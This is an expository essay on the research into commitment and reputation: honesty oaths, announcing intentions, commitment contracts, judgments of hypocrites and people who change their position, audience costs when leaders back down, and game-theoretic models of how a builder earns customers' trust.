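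In these studies, participants rolled a die or picked a number in private and then reported it. Researchers could not identify individual liars and could only estimate dishonesty for whole groups, by comparing the reports with what chance would produce. Participants therefore risked almost nothing by breaking an oath. Oaths still had a small effect, probably because they make it harder to excuse a lie to oneself. That would also fit a finding, cited by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, that oaths influence occasional liars but not habitual ones. Oaths may work better when people can communicate with one another. In the same researchers' preprint, oaths raised honesty by 0.50 standard deviations when participants could communicate and by 0.20 when they could not, although this comparison was exploratory.

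The largest trial, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, appeared in print in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2025. It tested 21 differently worded oaths, which 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected, on 21,506 British and American participants. They played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, and an organization that writes its own oath without testing it might easily end up with one of those. The stakes were small, so the results are a poor guide to what an oath on a real tax return would do.

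### When telling people is enough

Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues found that telling other people about a plan can make a person less likely to carry it out. They explain this in terms of *identity goals*, such as becoming a lawyer or a good parent. A person can feel closer to such a goal by working toward it or by collecting symbols of it, and an announced intention may serve as a symbol. If others already see her as a future lawyer, she has less need to study.

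Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, tested whether people act differently on their intentions when someone else knows about them, in four experiments with German students. In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them, supposedly to check that the student had understood the instructions, or said the page was there by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had gone unread reported acting on them on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for the others. Because these were self-reports, the next experiment measured work directly. Law students who had said they meant to make the best of their educational opportunities received a set of criminal cases to solve. They worked for about 42 minutes if the experimenter had looked at their answer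 and about 46 minutes if she hadn't.

The gap was largest in the third experiment, in which aspiring clinical psychologists who said they intended to study videos of therapy sessions could then watch one for up to 40 minutes.

| Commitment to becoming a clinical psychologist | Experimenter noticed the intention | Experimenter ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.0 minutes | 39.2 minutes |
| Weak | 30.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

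Only the strongly committed students were affected, as the theory predicts, but there were just 13 of them. In the last experiment, 24 law students showed how much they felt like a jurist by choosing from pictures of a judge in increasing sizes. Those who had told a group about their career plans chose larger pictures.

Studies with groups this small tend to exaggerate any effects they find, as the failure of the essay experiments on free choice has shown. Independent replications should have settled the matter by now, but most of the follow-up work has tested other questions. In the blog post *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, the academic Glessmer (2025) looked for a clear answer and did not find one. In a 2019 study that Glessmer did find, people who saw themselves as green generally intended to act green, but this link disappeared among those who had already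 done a lot for the environment and who learned that most people shared their values. *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion* applied the idea to good deeds in two experiments and reports that people strive less to be good after others have recognized a good act. These results fit the theory, but neither study repeats the original test.

If the effect is real, it does not contradict the energy studies. Anyone could read a household's meter, whereas nobody could have said whether a law student had made "the best possible use" of her opportunities. The students got credit for their plans and risked nothing by dropping them. In the attic example, suppose the neighbors' admiration for the homeowner's plan gives her 3 of the 15 units at once, whether or not she does the work. Doing the job then adds only 12 later, which she counts as 7.2, so the job is worth −2.8 to her instead of −1, and she needs a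 stake above 2.8. A vague announcement to a polite audience would make her less likely to insulate the attic, but she might still do it if she named a date and a neighbor was likely to ask about it. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the problem by stating exactly how often or how well they will do something, so that the audience can check, but they did not test this.

### Money on deposit

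A commitment contract removes doubt about whether anyone will notice a failure. Bank records, a gym's entry log or a urine test shows whether the person has met the goal, and the penalty is a sum fixed in advance. Economists have mainly studied who signs these contracts and whether the contracts work.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines, which offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that would stay locked until a date or balance the client had picked. Clients received nothing extra for giving up access to their money, yet 202 of them (28 percent) opened an account. After a year, average savings among all 710, including those who had declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were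 more likely to sign up, as the theory of present bias predicts.

The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Smokers paid their own money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Eleven percent of smokers offered the contract accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the gap remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on the 89 percent who declined, it raised the pass rate among those who signed by about 27 points.

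Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) tested whether a contract could make an exercise habit last. Employees of a large American company earned money for each visit to the company gym for four weeks. Such payments usually work only until they stop, and here too they had little lasting effect on their own. Some employees could then stake their own money on continuing to use the gym for two more months. Only about one in eight did so, but the group offered this option was still exercising more several years later.

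These averages look good, but some of the people included in them are in the position of the neighbor with a stake of 2. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income clients of a Philippine bank an account with regular installments and let them choose the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of those who opened an account defaulted and incurred the penalty they had chosen. John concludes that these savers knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too weak to keep them saving.

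Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, raise a more basic doubt about whether people accept commitment contracts because they want help with self-control. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalized them for going to the gym too little. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. The researchers also offered contracts that penalized people for going too often. Present bias gives nobody a reason to want such a contract, yet about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Many of them had evidently not thought hard about what they were signing, or were trying to please whoever was asking.

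Carrera and colleagues found almost no link between gym members' present bias and whether they signed a contract, though the two should be linked if contracts attracted mainly people who understood their own weakness. When the researchers gave members information about their self-control problems, fewer wanted a contract. They estimate that offering the contracts left members worse off overall, and that paying them for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

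## How people judge hypocrites and those who change their position

A commitment contract sets the penalty for failure in advance. When customers, neighbors or voters impose the penalty, its size depends on how they judge the person who let them down. If a builder advertises against padded bills and then pads a homeowner's bill, she can hold both the extra charge and the advertisement against him. Suppose instead that he never pads a bill but, after years of praising fixed quotes, announces that charging by the hour is fairer. He has deceived nobody, but some customers will think less of him for changing his position.

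### Hypocrisy as a false signal

People may dislike a hypocrite because he seems weak-willed, or because he seems worse than other wrongdoers, having evidently known that the act was wrong. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed a different reason in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). When a person condemns an act, listeners infer that he doesn't do it himself and think better of him. If he does do it, he has won their good opinion by misleading them. Jordan and colleagues call this *false signaling* and tested the idea in five studies.

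An initial study, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, tested whether condemning bad conduct makes people look virtuous. The 619 participants read stories in which someone condemned misconduct, such as an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs or a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of the character who condemned it, but only when the story didn't say how that character behaved. Observers seem to use condemnation to judge people's character when they don't know how those people behave.

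Condemning bad conduct also improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that", perhaps because a direct claim to virtue sounds like boasting, whereas condemnation seems to be about somebody else. If condemnation is the stronger signal, it should also cause more resentment when it turns out to be false. Participants did think less of a character who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of one who downloaded music and denied it. A dislike of lying cannot explain the difference, because only the denial was a plain lie.

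Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it, no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The confession helped only if it corrected the false impression that the condemnation had created. Admitting to some other, equally serious wrong did not help.

Jordan concluded that false signaling accounts for all of the extra dislike of hypocrites. That is a strong claim to base on finding no difference between two groups. The participants also judged strangers in short stories and were told the truth about each character's conduct, whereas a homeowner would have to discover the padded bill herself.

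### What observers count as hypocrisy

*From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews the wider research and argues that observers must first notice that a person's words and deeds differ, and then explain the difference. They condemn the person if they conclude that he has claimed a moral benefit he did not deserve. Such benefits include looking or feeling virtuous, being trusted, and having the right to judge others.

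False signaling fits this definition, but the definition also covers cases in which nobody is deceived. In one study, 75 percent of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo. The daughter presumably knows about her parent's tattoo, and few people would doubt that the parent means what she says, but the parent seems to lack the right to forbid it.

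People who preach against their own past conduct pose a similar problem for the false-signaling account. Effron and colleagues imagine a scientist who built a successful career on manipulated data analyses and now wants to speak out against them. On that account, if she is open about her past, people should treat her the same whether or not she profited from it. But Effron and Dale Miller found that people think a reformed wrongdoer has more right to preach if she has suffered for what she did. Observers apparently also consider whether it is fair for someone to enjoy both the rewards of a misdeed and the satisfaction of condemning it. Jordan and colleagues therefore seem to have identified the main cause of the penalty, but probably not the only one.

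Several circumstances make observers more or less likely to conclude that they are looking at a hypocrite:

- **Order.** Participants judged a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio and then failed to practice it more harshly than one who had the lapse first. They assumed that the latter had learned a lesson.
- **Ambiguity.** When an executive passed over two Black employees and privately explained that he thought Black people unsuited to management, a history of championing racial equality made him look more hypocritical. When he said that the two weakest candidates happened to be Black, the same history made his decision look less racist.
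- **Culture.** Americans, Japanese and Indonesians all condemned a minor misdeed more harshly if the culprit had preached against it, but the increase was largest among Americans.

People's judgments of hypocrisy also depend on their allegiance to the accused. William Bennett, a former American education secretary who edited *The Book of Virtues*, gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics saw hypocrisy, while his defenders noted that he had never spoken against gambling. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy* describes how people who want to defend someone can always find such a detail to make the comparison seem unfair, because no two situations are exactly alike.

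*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two preregistered studies with 962 people. Participants blamed a person more for an environmentally damaging act if he had spoken in favor of climate protection than if he had said nothing. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the hypocrite belonged to the participant's own political side. A public figure's hypocrisy may therefore draw little extra blame from the people whose support he needs most.

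Evidence from business suggests that people also penalize hypocrisy outside the laboratory, but that the penalty depends on what they can find out. Some American companies secretly backdated stock options, which breaks the rules of corporate governance. When this became public, share prices fell further at companies that had earlier promoted good governance than at those that had promoted other good causes. Another study found that shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not the companies carried them out, probably because the shareholders did not check.

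A penalty also deters people only if they expect it. In a preliminary study that Effron and colleagues describe, participants recorded a video praising a value and then wrote about a time when they had failed to live up to it. They underestimated how much the contrast would lower observers' opinion of them. This may be one reason hypocrisy is common despite the penalty. Another is that some people are content to look moral without making the sacrifices that morality requires, as experiments on unobserved choices also suggest.

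### When candor costs more than hypocrisy

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that people who expect to tell some lies do better by saying that lying is always wrong than by stating a looser standard. This is the opposite of what should happen if observers punish false signals. In a university laboratory, 10 percent of participants said privately that lying is always wrong, but 29 percent said they would take this position in public if they wanted people to trust them.

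In one experiment, 564 Americans read an interview with a fictional candidate for local office from their own party. Depending on the version, he said that it is never okay for a politician to lie, said that it is sometimes okay, or didn't mention the subject. Participants rated him on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after learning that he had lied about where his campaign money came from.

| Candidate's position on lying | Would vote for him, before the lie | Would vote for him, after | Seems moral, before | Seems moral, after | Seems hypocritical, after |
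|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 | 4.92 | 2.79 | 5.66 |
| Sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 1.96 | 4.97 |
| Said nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 2.94 | 5.24 |

The candidate who condemned all lying lost the most support when participants learned of his lie, and they considered him the biggest hypocrite. But he ended up well ahead of the frank candidate, who had lost most of his support before anyone knew that he had lied.

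The false-signaling account predicts that people will judge a candidate who preached honesty and then lied clearly more harshly than one who told the same lie but had said nothing beforehand. Participants did think the first candidate was more hypocritical, but they rated the two as about equally moral, which does not fit the account well. Before the lie, his strict position had made him seem more committed to honesty than the silent candidate. After it, he lost that advantage but was not rated significantly lower than the silent candidate. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, accept that hypocrites do not always incur an extra penalty. One possible reason in this case is that voters assume every politician claims to be honest, so even the silent candidate seemed to have broken a promise.

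Huppert and colleagues think the frank candidate did poorly because observers see a man who says that lying is sometimes okay as likely to lie again. In an earlier experiment with 1,021 people, this expectation lowered the frank candidate's moral rating about four times as much as his lack of hypocrisy raised it. The comparison is less precise than it looks, because the scale for expected honesty included a question about how committed the candidate was to honesty, which is close to asking whether he was moral.

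The result also holds beyond politicians and selfish lies. In another experiment, 600 participants judged an anonymous player who had lied at his own expense to help someone else. They still preferred a player who said that lying is never okay to one who said it is sometimes okay, whether they learned of his view before or after the lie. Even participants who themselves thought that lying is sometimes okay judged others harshly for saying so. A player who said that lying is *rarely* okay fared better, which suggests a limit to the finding. "Sometimes okay" doesn't specify which lies are acceptable, so listeners may assume the speaker means the worst ones.

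Observers forgive honest hypocrites but not frank candidates, though both admit to something discreditable. The honest hypocrite admits to doing something he considers wrong. He still accepts the standard, so listeners can hope that he will improve. The frank candidate no longer accepts the standard. A builder who admitted with shame that he had padded bills might lose less business than one who explained that padding is sometimes reasonable.

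### The hypocrisy norm

People will condemn a hypocrite even when they object to neither his words nor his deeds. Someone who admires vegans but sees nothing wrong with eating meat may still look down on a vegan campaigner caught eating a steak. Critics of Al Gore's environmental campaigning who have no objection to large houses still reproached him for living in luxury. In most moral judgments a good statement partly makes up for a bad act, but a hypocrite's good statements make people judge him more harshly.

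In *The function of hypocrisy norms* (2025), Schaefer and Jeffers call this pattern of judgment the *hypocrisy norm* and argue that it keeps moral talk reliable. In their game, a vegan organization is hiring for a comfortable job. An applicant knows whether she is a committed vegan, but the employer has only her word for it. The job is worth 1 to any applicant. The employer gets 1 from hiring a vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, from hiring nobody.

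If talk is free, every applicant claims to be vegan and the claim tells the employer nothing. The employer then hires only if the share of vegans among applicants is greater than *a*. Now suppose that people punish hypocrites, so that a false claim costs *c* on average. A meat-eater who lies her way into the job ends up with

1 − *c*,

compared with 0 if she tells the truth. If *c* is greater than 1, she tells the truth, and the employer can believe anyone who claims to be vegan. If *c* is less than 1, lying still pays. As with a public pledge, *c* shrinks with the chance of being caught, so if people catch one meat-eater in four, the penalty has to be worth more than four times the job. This may help explain why hypocrisy over something harmless can provoke such anger.

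In the model, critics object to the mismatch between words and conduct rather than to the conduct itself. They do so to protect the value of everyone's word, including that of people whose cause they don't share. The model shows what the norm against hypocrisy could achieve, but not whether the norm arose for that reason. The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) presents the work as a first step, with experiments to follow.

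Huppert's findings on political candidates suggest that the penalty for hypocrisy is often too small to deter false claims of honesty. Like the job applicants, a politician who is asked about lying cannot stay silent. The candidate who claimed perfect honesty was rated higher than the frank one, whether or not people knew he had lied. A dishonest politician would therefore claim perfect honesty whatever his chance of exposure, and voters would learn nothing from the claim. Ratings of a fictional candidate are a rough guide to how much exposure would hurt a real one, but the gap was large.

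Condemning hypocrisy can also do harm. The MIT Press Reader's *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* argues that accusing others flatters the accuser and encourages standards of consistency that nobody can meet. Some of the protesters who shouted "Hypocrite!" outside the house of an adviser to Boris Johnson, over breaches of pandemic rules, were not following the distancing rules themselves. People who fear such accusations may also stop speaking about moral questions altogether, which Jordan and Sommers consider a loss to society.

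### Changing a stated position

The philosophical paper *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* distinguishes hypocrisy from a change of mind. A person who once opposed a policy and now supports it may have been sincere both times, but observers often penalize her anyway. Allgeier and colleagues named this reaction in *The Waffle Phenomenon* (1979), which reports that people judged those whose attitudes had shifted more negatively than those whose attitudes had stayed the same.

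The reasons a person first gave for a position affect how harshly others judge her for abandoning it. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with more than 5,000 Americans. Effron and colleagues describe one in which a political leader first opposed gay marriage and later acted to support it. He had based his opposition either on respect for tradition, a moral reason, or on the cost of changing government systems, a practical one. Participants thought the leader was significantly more hypocritical when he had given the moral reason, even if they welcomed his new view. Across the studies, people also considered leaders who had abandoned a moral position less effective and less worthy of support.

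Leaders therefore take a risk when they present a position as a matter of principle. Doing so attracts supporters, as Huppert's candidates showed, but listeners take it as a promise never to change. If a leader instead opposes a policy because of its costs, listeners can see why the leader's position changes when the costs fall.

People who change their position may seem hypocritical partly because the change surprises observers. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that participants found a person who switched sides less hypocritical if they knew she had happened to overhear arguments against her old view. People who violated a belief also seemed more hypocritical if they had expressed it with confidence than if they had expressed it with doubt. Moral positions may be the ones that observers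 least expect people to give up.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

Changing position can also make someone seem less competent. In the model Falk and Zimmermann (2017) develop in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, able people tend to be right the first time and seldom need to change their judgments, so observers can treat consistency as evidence of ability.

A simplified version shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the homeowner hires a surveyor to say whether her floor joists are sound, and he inspects them twice. A skilled surveyor is right 90 percent of the time on each visit, and an unskilled one 60 percent, with each visit independent of the other. The two verdicts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

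0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

for a skilled surveyor and

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

for an unskilled one. If half of all surveyors are skilled, the homeowner who hears the same verdict twice should put the chance that hers is skilled at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.52), or 61 percent. If he changes his verdict, the chance falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27 percent. She has learned something about him without lifting a floorboard.

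In a laboratory experiment in which some participants relied on others, Falk and Zimmermann found that people value consistency in those they rely on. If a surveyor realizes this and his second inspection contradicts his first, he can keep quiet about the second result and repeat the first verdict.

Hiding a change of mind does the most damage when the later evidence is better. Suppose an unskilled surveyor brings a moisture meter on his second visit and is now right 80 percent of the time. When the two verdicts conflict, the chance that the later one is correct is

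(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44,

or 73 percent. A surveyor who sticks to his first verdict to protect his name will be wrong in nearly three out of four such cases.

The homeowner could take into account that unskilled surveyors have a reason to repeat their first verdict. If all of them did so and skilled surveyors reported honestly, only a skilled surveyor would ever admit to changing his verdict, and she should hire him again. Observers who reason this way would admire a change of mind as a sign that someone is secure in their ability. The results on changed attitudes suggest that most people instead make the simpler inference that a change of mind shows a lack of skill.

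### Leaders who back down

Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to threats of war. An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses by making a public threat or promise and then backing down. James Fearon (1994) set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two governments want the same prize, and at every moment each can fight, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer the crisis lasts, the more support a leader loses by backing down.

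Say that a war would cost a leader 6 units, and that each week of the crisis adds 2 to the cost of backing down. After two weeks, backing down costs 4, and the leader would rather do that than fight. After three weeks the costs are equal, and from then on fighting is the lesser evil. In general, a leader becomes committed after

*w* / *a*

weeks, where *w* is the cost of war and *a* is the weekly rise in the audience cost. A rival whose public adds only 0.5 a week would need twelve weeks to become equally committed, so the rival is more likely to give way first. Fearon concluded that governments with strong domestic audiences, such as democracies, can make their intentions more credible.

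The rising penalty for retreat also helps to reveal who is bluffing. A leader who would lose 20 by going to war needs ten weeks to become committed, and until then each week only makes his eventual retreat worse for him. He has reason to get out early, so a leader who stays in is more likely to mean what he says. But both sides may stay in until retreating would be worse for each of them than fighting, and then they fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

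Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might not carry out. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbor. In one version the president stayed out from the beginning, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Approval was lower after the empty threat. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people. Respondents seemed mainly concerned about damage to the country's reputation, which suggests that they were thinking of how foreign governments would react to its next threat.

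Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that this comparison combines two objections. Some people disapprove of the president for breaking his word, and others for threatening force in the first place. They added a version in which the president made the threat and carried it out, which allowed them to split the total penalty:

(approval for staying out − approval for threatening and fighting) + (approval for threatening and fighting − approval for threatening and backing down).

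Kertzer and Brutger divide the total penalty for backing down into a belligerence cost, for making the threat, and a penalty for inconsistency, for not carrying it out. If approval were 60 percent for staying out, 52 percent for fighting and 40 percent for backing down, the belligerence cost would be 8 points and the penalty for inconsistency 12, for a total of 20. They concluded that earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about inconsistency. People who favor military force mainly punished the retreat, and people who oppose it mainly punished the threat. This way of dividing the penalty is imperfect, because approval for the president who carried out his threat also reflects what people think of the fighting.

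Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much in practice. They searched crises since 1945 for cases where fear of domestic punishment had shaped events and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear threats, which they considered imprudent. Voters cared more about whether a policy was right than about whether it matched an earlier statement, and their concern for national honor did not depend on whether the president had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not see audience costs in the way the theory requires.

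The rarity of such cases undermines the claim that leaders routinely use the penalty to make others believe them. It does not show that the penalty is small, since a severe penalty would also make leaders avoid empty threats. A leader who fears the penalty can speak vaguely enough that nobody can be certain whether he kept his word. The builder can do the same by advertising "fair prices" instead of fixed ones.

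### When people forgive a change of mind, and when they reward persistence

Observers are more forgiving when they can see a reason for the change that doesn't reflect badly on the person. Overheard arguments had this effect in the SPSP summary, as did practical reasons in the studies of political leaders. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that a president who backed down from a threat lost much less support if he explained that he had received new information. Similarly, the builder who raises his price after finding rotten joists under the floor can show his customer what changed, though she may dislike paying more.

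Explanations work less well for moral positions. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt tested several ways to soften the reaction to leaders who changed a moral position, with limited success. Leaders who cited a transformative personal experience or blamed outside circumstances seemed somewhat more courageous but no less hypocritical. A person can therefore gain some admiration for changing their position and still lose trust.

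The penalty for changing position can make it worthwhile to persist in an error. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, studied people who stick with a failing choice, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. Observers considered these people more trustworthy than those who cut their losses, and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. That trust had some basis, since those who had persisted later returned about 15 percent more money than those who had given up. Persistence seems to be evidence that a person will not abandon others when it suits him. It is much weaker evidence that his judgment is sound, and a manager can earn trust by continuing to spend someone else's money on a doomed project.

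The incentive to stick to an earlier judgment can be weaker when observers find out how things turned out. For example, a homeowner who never sees under her floor can judge a surveyor only by his two assessments of it, and she will prefer one who gave the same answer twice. If she later takes up the boards, she can judge him by the state of the joists, and it matters much less whether he changed his mind.

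## When a record of past conduct makes honesty pay

A builder fears his customers' judgment more when he hopes to get more work. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how much future business a seller must expect before he will treat today's buyer honestly.

Suppose a builder fits one kitchen at a time, each for a different homeowner. He can work carefully, which produces high quality, or cut corners. Before seeing any of his work, the homeowner either trusts him and orders a custom kitchen or plays it safe and orders standard units. The table gives the builder's payoff first and the homeowner's second.

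| | Homeowner trusts him | Homeowner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting corners earns the builder 1 more whatever the homeowner orders. She can work this out, so she orders standard units, and each of them gets 1. A carefully built custom kitchen would have given him 2 and her 3, but he has no way to commit to careful work.

### Repeating the sale

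In a *repeated game*, players face the same choice again and again and can react to what happened before. Here the builder stays in business while each homeowner is new, cares only about her own kitchen, and knows how he treated every earlier customer. He gives each job a weight of *δ* relative to the one before it. This number, between 0 and 1, is his *discount factor*, and his average payoff is

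(1 − *δ*)(*u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …),

where *u*₀ is his payoff from the first job, *u*₁ from the second, and so on. The factor 1 − *δ* scales the sum so that a builder who earns 2 on every job averages 2. A *δ* close to 1 describes a patient builder, or one who is almost sure to get another job after this one.

Suppose homeowners trust the builder until he cuts corners and never trust him again afterward. If he always works carefully, he averages 2. If he cuts corners, he gets 3 once and 1 on every later job, for an average of

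3(1 − *δ*) + *δ* = 3 − 2*δ*.

Careful work pays at least as well as cutting corners if *δ* is 1/2 or more. But homeowners might expect the builder to cut corners whatever he has done before. They would then all order standard units, and he could do no better than cut corners. Both patterns are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Mailath (2007) notes in *Reputation Effects* that once *δ* reaches 1/2, the builder's average in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2.

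The theory allows for honest trade but doesn't predict it. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, trace the problem to the assumption that everyone already knows what the builder is like. Under that assumption, even if he has built a hundred kitchens carefully, the next homeowner learns nothing about him from that record and has no particular reason to expect careful work in hers.

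### One chance in a thousand

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that permanent distrust can become impossible if buyers have a small doubt about the builder's type. Suppose homeowners think there is one chance in 1,000 that the builder is a *commitment type*, a player who always takes the same action whatever the incentives. Here, that means a craftsman who always does good work. Otherwise he is the ordinary builder in the table. If the ordinary builder is patient enough, he now averages close to 2 in every equilibrium.

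If the homeowner expects careful work with probability *p*, trusting him is worth 3*p* to her and playing safe is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. She trusts him if *p* is at least one half.

Now suppose the ordinary builder imitates the craftsman and works carefully on every job. A homeowner who distrusts him must have put the chance of careful work below one half. When she gets careful work anyway, later homeowners revise their belief that he is a craftsman using Bayes' rule:

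new belief = old belief / *p*.

Since *p* was below one half, the belief more than doubles. It never falls, because a careful job is always at least as likely from a craftsman as from an ordinary builder. After nine careful jobs for distrustful homeowners, the belief has risen from 1 in 1,000 to more than 512 in 1,000. The next homeowner therefore expects careful work with a probability above one half and trusts him, so distrust can last for nine jobs at most.

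The worst case for the builder is that all nine come at the start, when they count most. He then earns 0 on nine jobs and 2 on all the rest, which averages

2*δ*⁹.

That is 1.83 if his discount factor is 0.99 and 1.98 if it is 0.999. He can always choose to imitate the craftsman, so no equilibrium can leave him with less. The same calculation works for other starting beliefs:

| Initial chance that he is a craftsman | Most jobs without trust | Guaranteed average, *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.99 | *δ* = 0.999 |
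|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A builder can get at least 1 by always cutting corners, so a guarantee of less than 1 is no use to him. The argument is therefore of little use to an impatient builder unless homeowners already have some confidence in him. For a patient builder, their initial confidence hardly matters, because confidence that doubles with each job makes up a thousandfold difference in ten jobs.

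### The chain store

This argument grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, described in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024). A chain has stores in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. If the rival opens, the chain can start a price war, which costs both sides 1, or share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival a profit. If the rival stays out, the chain earns more than 1.

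A price war in the last town would protect nothing, so the chain would share the market there and the rival enters. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Every rival enters and the chain never fights. Economists call this the chain-store paradox, because a rival who had watched the chain fight a hundred others would surely hesitate.

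In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by letting rivals suspect that the chain might be a type that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, since sharing even one market would show that it is ordinary. Rivals foresee this and stay out until near the end. The number of towns left when they start to enter depends on their initial suspicion, not on the total number of towns. If an unopposed rival gains 1 and rivals initially see a one in 1,000 chance that the chain always fights, they stay out until roughly the last ten towns, whether the chain has 50 stores or 5,000. A moneylender who pursues every small debt benefits in the same way.

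These early results depended on the type that rivals had in mind. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist can produce a wide range of outcomes by picking the right odd type. Levine and Fudenberg avoided this problem by working out the least a patient player can earn instead of exactly what everyone will do. That minimum holds as long as homeowners think there is some chance that the builder is the craftsman who is always careful, even if they also suspect that he is careful only on even-numbered jobs, or only until his tenth anniversary in business.

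### Steady conduct without steady character

In this theory, the ordinary builder has no scruples but may still do careful work for years. No builder has to be a craftsman who always does careful work, as long as homeowners cannot rule out that one exists. The builder is deterred from cheating, so he doesn't need to be honest in every setting. He might deal honestly with customers, whose reports reach other customers, and still cheat at cards.

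However, the theorem limits what he earns and not what he does. Wolitzky stresses that the builder need not always work carefully in equilibrium. He might do better with a reputation for being *usually* honest. Homeowners would trust a builder who they thought did careful work two-thirds of the time, and he would average

(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 3) = 2⅓.

But that reputation takes longer to earn, because a mixed record looks much like the record of someone who cuts corners half the time.

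The result also depends on the homeowners being newcomers. A property developer who orders hundreds of kitchens may suspect that the builder will work carefully only until the developer starts to trust him, and will cut corners from then on. If the developer keeps ordering standard units, he gets 2 per kitchen as long as the careful work continues. If he trusted the builder and the builder then began cutting corners, he would be left with 1. A long record of careful work on standard units cannot rule this out, since it does not show how the builder would treat a client who trusted him.

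### When customers see only results

A homeowner usually hears how a kitchen turned out but not how carefully the builder worked, and careful work sometimes goes wrong. Suppose careful work turns out well two times in three and careless work one time in three. Mailath and Samuelson report that if homeowners are sure the builder is the ordinary type, then in the only equilibrium he cuts corners on every job and averages 1. A small chance that he is a craftsman again guarantees a patient builder close to 2. Reputation therefore adds more here than when homeowners know how carefully he worked, because in that case honest trade was possible even without it.

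A reputation also takes much longer to build. Mailath and Samuelson's proof measures how much the next homeowner learns from each job done for a distrustful one. Starting from one chance in 1,000, their formula allows about 122 such jobs on average, instead of nine. The guarantee disappears at a discount factor of 0.99 and is about 1.76 at 0.999.

The builder's reputation cannot last once he has built it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved this for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single sale, such as careful work. Suppose a craftsman's kitchens fail one time in three and a corner-cutter's two times in three. After decades of good kitchens, homeowners are 99 percent sure that the builder is a craftsman rather than a corner-cutter. If a kitchen then fails, the homeowners' confidence falls only to 98 percent. The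 same failure would have cut their confidence from 50 percent to 33.

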